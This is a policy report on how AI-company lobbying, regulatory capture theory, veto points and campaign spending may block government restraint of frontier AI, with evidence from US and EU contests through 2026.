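# Industry lobbying and regulatory capture as obstacles to government restraint of AI

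## What do lobbying, capture and state-led restraint mean?

Lobbying is the attempt to influence lawmakers or officials directly, through meetings, letters, testimony and draft texts. Regulatory capture, a stronger and more contested idea, is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because an industry influenced the people who made the policy. Both matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because many published proposals for safely reaching much more capable AI systems, called transition plans, depend on governments limiting what AI companies may build or release. Such binding limits are state-led restraint, where "state" means government in general, not a US state.

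Companies that resist such a plan have money, expertise and a large stake in the outcome, and they can try to stop the limits, delay them or weaken them. If they usually succeed, even when the public is worried about AI, a plan that assumes government action depends on something that may never happen. Four recent contests give evidence on whether companies usually succeed: the 2024 veto of California's AI safety bill SB 1047, the drive to override the AI laws of US states, the money that AI interests spent on the 2026 US elections, and the European Union's decision to amend and delay parts of its AI Act.

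### A ladder of restraint

Governments can restrain a company a little or a lot. The rungs below run from the mildest measure to the most severe.

| Rung | What the government requires | What the company gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans, test results or incidents | Staff time and some secrecy |
| Audit | Let outsiders inspect records and systems | Control over who sees inside |
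| Liability | Pay for harm that its systems cause | An unpredictable share of future income |
| Licensing | Get permission before training or releasing a model | Control over timing, and the certainty of being able to release at all |
| Compute cap | Train with no more than a fixed amount of computing power | A main means of building stronger systems |
| Halt | Stop developing or releasing certain systems | The product itself, for as long as the halt lasts |

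Drafts in the US Congress in 2026 already reached well up this ladder. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would bind developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a safety plan, disclose before each release which risks they had assessed, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day.

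*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that went further, combining a duty of care for AI firms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, with a federal power to block models. After the November elections, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

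Companies' resistance should grow with each rung because each rung costs them more. A company has reason to spend up to roughly what a rule would cost it to fight that rule. Writing and publishing a safety plan is cheap. A halt takes away everything a model would have earned, and if it binds only some companies, their rivals can take the lead. The upper rungs also let an official refuse permission, and companies find that risk hard to budget for.

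This expectation is drawn from incentives and will not hold everywhere. A company may fear open-ended liability more than a licence with clear conditions, and it may fight a mild disclosure rule because it expects harsher ones to follow. A licence can even be worth lobbying for if competitors cannot get one. The modern theory of capture grew out of that last possibility.

### Two versions of capture

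In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, but readers have associated the phrase with him ever since.

Stigler's reasoning starts from a resource that only the state has, the power to coerce. An industry could use that power to obtain cash, but the money would attract new firms that would take a share, so an industry with political strength usually prefers control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not let any new trunk line start since its creation in 1938. Railways limited competition from trucks more subtly. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served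 only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The AI equivalent would be a licence so expensive that only today's leading developers could afford it.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that most people who discuss capture in AI governance have this version in mind. Dickinson (2026) makes a recent case for it in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that badly designed technology laws concentrate their benefits on incumbents and spread their costs thinly over everyone else, so the largest technology companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. Some opponents of AI safety rules go further and call the rules themselves a product of capture.

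Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong, as an essay in the online magazine ProMarket argues, and his account also leaves out much of what people now complain about. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) broadens it, defining capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This definition covers rules that shut out rivals. It also covers what the book calls corrosive capture, where rules are too weak, go unenforced or are removed.

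One of their examples resembles the current fight over AI. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal savings institutions. The rulings left these firms with fewer rules to follow, but did not hurt new entrants, which was the harm Stigler worried about.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has made a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. A diluted AI disclosure law could easily be a case of weak capture, which would not be a reason to repeal it.

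### Why a defeated bill does not prove capture

For Wei and colleagues, the wider version of capture requires that a policy outcome go against the public interest and that it result from industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes bad policies that no company sought, which are another kind of policy failure, and good policies that companies lobbied for. Companies' participation may have improved those good policies, since they know things about AI systems that officials do not.

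Carpenter and Moss want a good deal of evidence before anyone makes a claim of regulatory capture. The accuser should define the public interest specifically enough that others could show the account to be wrong, and show that policy visibly shifted away from it. The accuser should also show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift, rather than only that it had a motive.

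Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill meant to shield Americans from energy costs attributed to data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. They argued that the bill did not go far enough, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). The bill's defeat does not show that the public lost anything, because the bill may have been a poor one or a stronger one may follow. Nor does it show that technology companies caused the defeat. To conclude that they did, despite the senators' stated reason, one would need evidence of what the companies did and whose vote it changed.

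The first part of the test, whether a policy goes against the public interest, is the harder one to apply to AI. Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals for AI regulation in 17 interviews with policy experts, so the answer depends heavily on whom one asks. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests treating the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as the statement of what the public wants, and looking for departures from them. That works when an agency enforces an old law weakly, but it is little help with a bill that never became law, and many of the fights over AI concern such bills. Carpenter and Moss add that deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, since voters can punish the lawmakers.

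So the evidence below will rarely justify the word "capture", even where industry influence is plain. This matters less for the transition plans than it might seem, because a plan that depends on a limit is in trouble if companies can block that limit, whether or not the limit was wise.

### Where a proposal can die

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal. A bill must get past every veto point to become law, so its opponents need to win at only one.

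In California, a bill that passes both chambers of the 120-member legislature goes to the governor, who can veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but almost never does. A company that fails to stop a bill in the legislature can therefore still stop it by persuading the governor to veto it.

The federal government can also override state AI laws, which is called preemption. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a law of its own. Federal agencies can sometimes do this too, as the banking regulators did, but only with powers that Congress has given them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states (Lau, Tolentino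 and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also said that the power lies with Congress, at an event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

How much a preemption law limits states depends on its wording. The House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but not from regulating how people use them. Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption.

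A federal law must pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate before a simple majority can pass them. Using this rule to block a bill is called a filibuster. *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (KIOS public radio, 2026) describes two ways around it. One is budget reconciliation, a special procedure for spending and taxes that probably couldn't be used for a licensing rule for AI models. The other is to abolish the filibuster. The majority party could do this on its own but has so far declined, partly because it expects to be in the minority again.

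Democrats won 56 Senate seats in November 2026, so from January they will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, an opinion piece in The New Republic, expresses doubt that they will find those votes for almost anything. Any AI bill that passed would still need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. But the 60-vote rule also protects state AI laws, because it stops a narrow majority from preempting them.

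The filibuster makes it harder to tell who blocked a bill. In *Déjà vu all over again* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026), Matt Glassman of Georgetown University says that majority parties like the rule because they can blame it when they "just don't want to do it". A senator who doesn't want to offend an AI company can also blame the filibuster when a bill fails.

Companies can also try to influence who holds office, for example by funding a super PAC. This is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not contribute to candidates or coordinate with them. It can pay for advertisements against a legislator who sponsored an AI bill, which may discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills.

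In the European Union (EU), the European Commission, its executive, drafts laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each amend the draft, and both must approve the same text. They usually settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. In the Council, most laws need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, so a few large countries acting together can block one. A company can therefore lobby the EU institutions in Brussels or its own national government. It may also get a second chance to influence a law after it has passed, because the Commission can propose to amend it. The Commission did so in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, the package that changed and delayed parts of the AI Act.

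### The companies and their differences

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the main targets of restraint. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude and has built its public identity around safety. Google develops its Gemini models through its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook, has released many of its models for anyone to download, so it would find it hard to meet any duty to control how people use them. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, and Mistral is France's best-known developer.

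Some companies that are not leading developers have as much at stake. Nvidia designs most of the chips these models run on and wants to sell them widely. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after what Lau and colleagues describe as months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Wei and colleagues recount that in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, promised donations to candidates who shared its opposition to what it called misguided regulation.

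These interests do not lead companies to a single position. A large developer that already tests its models loses little from a law that makes testing compulsory, and may gain if the law forces competitors to pay for the same work. A smaller developer may prefer an exemption. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. The industry also split publicly over SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk endorsed it.

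## Why can a few companies outweigh a worried public?

Voters far outnumber the people who run or own AI companies and can vote out lawmakers who ignore the public, so it isn't obvious why the companies should ever win. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations, four of which are relevant to AI. Each leads to a different prediction about when companies will get their way.

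### Few losers, many winners

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group of people with a common interest will not automatically act on it.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $400 million each, or $2 billion in all, and would be worth $30 to each of 130 million households, or $3.9 billion. The rule's total benefit would be almost twice its cost. But if any one company could cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points by spending $20 million on lobbying, it would save $40 million on average, twice what it spent. It would therefore have reason to lobby even if the other four did nothing.

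A household with $30 at stake barely changes the odds by spending a day calling legislators, and it will get its $30 anyway if other people make the calls. Economists call this free riding. If every household gave one dollar, the supporters would have $130 million, more than the $100 million the five companies would spend between them, but each household does better by keeping its dollar.

Companies can also free-ride on each other, but when there are only five, each has enough at stake to act alone and can see who has not contributed. Olson (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *collective action*, describes a typical result as the "exploitation of the great by the small", in which the largest members bear more than their share of the cost.

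According to Econlib's profile of him, Olson thought that large groups could organise, but only if organisers gave people some further reason to join. A membership body might offer insurance or legal advice, for example. His model also assumes self-interest, but someone who believes that AI could kill their children is not weighing up $30, and may campaign whatever the odds. So the theory predicts that companies will turn up at nearly every hearing, whatever the polls say, while public-interest groups will manage only some of them unless a few donors or a large membership body pays their costs.

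### One refusal is enough

Suppose a bill must get through five stages, such as a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers and then the governor's signature. If it has an independent 80 percent chance at each stage, it becomes law 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If a company persuades the governor's advisers and the chance of a signature falls to 40 percent, the bill's overall chance halves to 16 percent. To get back to 33 percent, supporters would have to raise the chance at each of the other four stages from 80 to about 95 percent.

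The calculation assumes that success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the next, which is rarely true. A bill that leaves committee with a large majority is probably popular in the full chamber too. If all five stages depended on a single thing, such as whether the ruling party wanted the bill, it would pass 80 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. The calculation also treats the text as fixed, but sponsors often weaken a bill to satisfy whoever is blocking it, so lobbying can change what the law requires without stopping it from passing.

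Sponsors can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 16 percent chance of success, a bill introduced five years in a row would have a 59 percent chance of passing at least once. The companies would have to defeat it every year, but AI moves so fast that delaying a bill for a few years may be worth nearly as much to them as defeating it permanently.

If veto points explain companies' success, companies should be better at stopping laws than at getting them passed, including the preemption law many of them want from Congress.

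### Influence without lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business holds a privileged position in politics because governments depend on it for investment, jobs and tax revenue. In a market economy, private firms decide whether to provide these, and officials can persuade firms but usually cannot compel them. Since voters blame governments for a weak economy, officials think about how firms will react before they propose anything. Through this structural power, a company can get what it wants without lobbying. For example, a governor might drop a licensing proposal for fear that a developer will build its next data centre in another state.

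This power is probably greatest where companies can easily take their investment elsewhere and the government badly wants it, and weaker where companies need the market more than the government needs them. The design of a rule can therefore affect how much power companies have over it. A company can escape a rule on developers based in California by moving, but it would have to give up its California customers to escape a rule on every model sold there.

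Structural power is hard to measure because it can work without a meeting or a donation. An official who warns that a bill will drive away investment may have reached that view alone, may be repeating what a company said, or may have wanted an excuse to oppose the bill. Researchers who count lobbyists will miss the first case and may misread the third.

### Quiet politics, and when noise helps the company

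Voters can punish politicians only for what they notice. Culpepper (2011) based a theory of business influence on this limit in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. He compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and reorganisations, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them. Political parties see few votes in the subject, so they mostly leave it alone. This lets organised managers shape the rules through their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, which Culpepper thinks matter more than campaign donations.

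In the Netherlands, managerial interests dominated a committee on takeover rules. Daniel Little's essay *Quiet politics* (2011) recounts that the committee's results suited the managers' highest priority, which was to keep companies' defences against hostile takeovers, though someone who expected reform might have called the committee a failure.

Culpepper's contrasting case is executive pay, which he calls "noisy" politics. When voters care about an issue, politicians can gain by confronting business, and technical expertise counts for less. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, the introduction to a 2021 journal issue on the theory, quotes his summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, his commentary on that journal issue, Culpepper (2021) judged that quiet politics was still strong after a decade of louder, more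 populist politics.

An issue can worry voters without being salient. Most voters may tell a pollster that AI frightens them and then vote on prices or immigration. According to the introduction to the journal issue, the articles show that salience is socially constructed, so campaigners can try to raise it and companies can try to keep it low. If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do best on provisions that few voters have heard of and worst when voters rank AI among their main concerns.

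Some technology companies may be an exception. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes the "platform power" of large companies, such as Amazon, Uber and Google, that control access to goods, services or information for large numbers of consumers. A company need not be a monopoly to have this power. According to a summary of the paper by Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper holds a chair, policymakers defer to these companies because users come to rely on their services in daily life.

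Public attention can then help the company, because many of the people paying attention are its customers. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, mentions that Google used its services to lobby Australians against laws that would have made it pay for news. Developers of popular chatbots could do something similar. This lobbying would probably work better against a halt, which takes away a product people use, than against an audit of a training process they never see. The most severe limits may therefore cost companies the most and also annoy the most voters.

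### Does money win?

None of these explanations requires companies to outspend everyone else, but a common complaint about lobbying is that the side with more money wins. The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Gilens and Page collected 1,779 cases from 1981 to 2002 where a national survey asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each case they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, using the latter as a stand-in for economic elites. They also recorded which powerful interest groups and industries took a side, and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

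Each set of preferences predicted adoption when Gilens and Page looked at it alone. When they put all three in one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, close to nothing, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The model gives these chances of adoption when one group's support changes and the others stay neutral:

| Whose support changes | Low support | High support |
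| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Low support among the affluent means that one in five favour the change, and high support means that four in five do. Low support among interest groups means that five groups strongly oppose the change and none favours it.

Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their findings. Critics focused on the near-zero figure for average citizens. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so it is hard to separate their influence statistically. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which average citizens had real influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4, and ran a similar regression. In more than 20 percent of trials, it estimated their influence at essentially zero. In the original data,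 he found 185 cases in which the two income groups were on opposite sides, and the middle-income group got its way in 47 percent of them.

Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), explains how middle-income people can get the policies they want even when their views differ from those of the affluent. In one of his invented examples, 72 percent of middle-income people and 60 percent of the affluent want more school funding, while 52 and 40 percent want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both questions, but a government that followed either group would fund schools first. Gilens replied that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison rests on 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes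 in more than two decades.

A newer objection is that Gilens, in related work, studies only proposals for which support differs by more than ten points between two income groups. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) sorts these proposals into those the rich like more and those the poor like more. Within each set, proposals with more support pass more often. But the proposals the rich like more pass more often overall and tend to have less support among the poor. When a researcher combines the two sets, the link between poor people's support and adoption can disappear, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

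Enns's simulations suggest that income groups' opinions are too similar for these data to show which group policy follows, and he does not claim to have shown that governments listen to the poor. When he treats the public as a single group, public opinion and business groups' positions both predict whether a policy is adopted, and he finds no statistically significant difference between the two effects.

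For AI, the finding on business groups matters more than the dispute over income, because a household at the 90th percentile, which earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, is a poor stand-in for the head of an AI company. Business influence appears in both Gilens and Page's analysis and Enns's. Gilens and Page attributed it largely to the number of business groups. About twice as many business groups as mass-membership groups took part in the average dispute, as Olson's theory would predict, while a single group of either kind had about the same influence. But Bashir points out that Gilens and Page added business interests to their list themselves, so the imbalance partly reflects that choice.

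These studies recorded which side groups took, not how much they spent. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues compared resources directly in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They followed a random sample of 98 federal lobbying issues for four years. Baumgartner (2008) counted 214 competing sides and 2,221 important participants, 40 percent of them government officials. Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. The side with more lobbyists, larger budgets and more donations from political action committees won only half the time, according to UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina publication.

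One case in *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) shows how a well-funded campaign can fail even when nobody fights it. In 2000 a coalition wanted to repeal a federal tax that fell hardest on the poor. Its supporters had good connections, plenty of campaign contributions and a former White House counsel as their lobbyist. The public liked the idea, and no organised group opposed it. The House passed the repeal with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it until the session was almost over.

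Baumgartner's own explanation suggests that AI companies' money can still do harm. In Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, he said that existing law already reflects what wealthy interests won in the past: "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." A study of new disputes will miss those earlier victories. Defending them also takes little lobbying. In an earlier paper from the project, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that supporters of the status quo engaged in far fewer lobbying activities than challengers did. A company can therefore win without spending much, which weakens the link between spending and success even where the company has great influence.

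Gilens and Page's data contain the same bias against change. When 80 percent of the public favoured a proposal, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. Even proposals with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups succeeded only 56 percent of the time. Enns, who disagrees with them about much else, confirmed this result.

Most of the heavier limits on AI development do not yet exist, so anyone who proposes one has to overcome this bias, while the companies already have the outcome they want. This is a more serious problem for transition plans than the size of lobbying budgets. Once a government had adopted a limit, though, the same bias would favor keeping it, and companies would have to campaign for its removal.

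Both studies probably miss some business influence. Gilens and Page included only issues that pollsters had asked about, so their data underrepresent narrow tax breaks and similar favours, on which a company may face no opposition. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 98-issue study, write that businesses do well in those conditions, and also when their opponents lack the resources to contest every decision. An AI bill involves many decisions that companies can contest, from the definition of a covered model to the rules an agency writes after the law passes.

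## How do AI companies influence policy, and what has been measured?

AI companies try to influence policy by lobbying officials, hiring people who used to work in government, shaping which questions lawmakers ask, withholding information, funding research and helping write technical standards. Researchers have examples of nearly all of these methods, but much less evidence of how much any of them changes policy.

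### Lobbying in Washington

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI lobbied Congress, the White House, the Small Business Administration and the Departments of Commerce and State. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that the subjects included copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials find it hard to refuse lobbying meetings because people see a refusal as a snub.

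Direct lobbying is the easiest channel to measure, because US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter.

| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
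| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The second-quarter figures come from Issue One, a group that works on money in politics. It also reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million. Meta's third-quarter total comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the other three come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

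Those three add up to $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the same companies' spending at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia used the tax law definition of lobbying and the other two used the one in lobbying law. The different definitions make it hard to compare Nvidia with the others, but they don't explain why two totals for the same three companies differ, so the companies' own figures are safer to use.

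Even the higher total is small for companies of this size, since Nvidia alone was worth about $6 trillion at the time. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million from all clients for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. In the second quarter, Issue One counted 111 lobbyists for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. It also found 31 lobbyists at outside firms who represented at least two of the six companies.

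Lobbying filings don't show which side a company took on a bill or whether its lobbying changed anyone's decision, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). For instance, Nvidia and Anthropic both listed export controls in the third quarter, but the filings don't show whether they wanted the same thing. Each filing also gives one total for all subjects, so Meta's $5.9 million covers more than AI.

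The filings leave out some lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic use a definition of lobbying that doesn't cover state governments, and super PACs report their donors separately. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a company on lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive who occasionally meets the president may not appear in the filings.

### Hiring former officials

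A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a public policy executive at Microsoft. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings on AI policy. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer and would probably have had at least one seat anyway.

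The experts disagreed about how much such moves matter. Two said the moves were not yet a major issue. Others expected more of them once the United States has AI rules, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules.

Companies also help pay for technical staff inside government. A former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation somewhat less likely. That could reflect company influence, or the experts may have found real flaws in the proposals.

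### Shaping what officials ask and know

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They used stories about AI's past and future to argue for some kinds of rules and to dismiss others as infeasible or even anti-American. But the senators decided whom to invite, so the hearings also reflect whom lawmakers already regarded as experts.

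A company can also write rules for itself before lawmakers do. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would take as its models became more capable. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that such policies set the agenda for regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger argument from Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

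Wei and colleagues say that self-regulation is often beneficial, and a voluntary policy can also serve as a first draft of a law. One way to judge whether a company's policy serves that purpose is to see whether the company supports a law that would make its commitments binding.

Officials also depend on companies for facts. One interviewee gave the example of GPT-4. OpenAI published less about it than about its earlier models, although other developers were still releasing such data. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the details from competitors, but regulators couldn't see them either.

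Having more data also helps companies in arguments. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military using its own statistics.

### Research and standards

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that large technology companies are major sponsors of the leading academic conferences on the harms of algorithms, including FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). The paper itself appeared at FAccT, and Wei and colleagues published theirs at AIES, so the sponsorship evidently doesn't keep critics out.

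Funding may affect which researchers and topics flourish more than it changes researchers' views. As one interviewee said, companies can support people who already agree with them without paying anyone to change their mind. Academics who study large models also often need computing power that only companies can provide. A field could therefore neglect questions that companies would rather avoid, even if every researcher in it were honest.

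The evidence on standard-setting is thinner. Technical standards spell out how to meet a general legal duty, for example how to test a model. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies can afford to take part more than other groups can, and one suggested that some might be deliberately slowing the work, but the paper documents no such case. The closest AI example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues write that it was drafted with industry participation and weakened at each stage until its human rights protections became optional, though they don't trace who asked for each change.

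### What the experts said

Many of these examples come from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI.

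| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academia | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much influence it has. The table may have prompted interviewees to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. The sample was not random, and it left out the people who know best what companies have tried. The study covered only harmful influence and took place before any of the four contests in this report had been decided.

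Most of the experts did not think US policy was already captured, though many were concerned about the amount of industry influence. They mostly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

### Counting capture in the news

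Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 signs of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology. They searched for these in 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances.

Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports published around the time of the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The researchers began with 24,629 search results, narrowed them to 181 Reuters articles, mostly by title, and sampled from those. They drew the other 25 articles at random from 100 they had already collected.

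How common a pattern looks depends heavily on how the articles are chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

The low Reuters figure could miss much of the lobbying in those months, because private meetings seldom make the news, while a minister's speech at a summit usually does. Press coverage is better evidence of the arguments people make in public. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

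The list of patterns is also very broad. One of the most frequent was breaking existing laws. A company that trains a model on books without permission may be breaking copyright law, but it has not changed any policy, so this would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. Another pattern is a government adopting the industry's framing, which can also happen because officials agree with it.

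Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This will have removed some mistakes, but another pair might have chosen different labels. The paper says it does not try to measure how much capture occurs.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

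Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it usually must publish a draft and consider public comments. A company could use this process for information capture by overwhelming the agency with technical material that other groups cannot match. Tran and colleagues tested whether businesses supply more evidence than other commenters.

Researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing short comments, duplicates and unusable files, they had 2,664. They then used a language model to find the sources each comment cited.

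A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. This is evidence against the idea that companies capture agencies through comments alone.

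The findings on trade associations are less reassuring. Tran and colleagues counted these groups separately from individual businesses, although they typically represent industry interests. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. A company can submit a short letter and leave the detailed legal argument to its association.

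A count of citations also misses technical claims that companies make without citing anything. These may be a company's greatest advantage, because an agency may have no way to check them. For example, a developer may tell an agency that a proposed test is impossible to run. Tran and colleagues did not examine what the citations were for or whether they affected officials. In many cases no rule has followed yet, so there is no outcome to compare with the comments.

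Research on other federal rules gives mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

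### Nvidia and the president

Nvidia's campaign against US limits on chip exports to China relied on personal access, which would not appear in public comment files. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with President Trump before the H200 decision of December 2025. The company also increased its spending on conventional lobbying from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae.

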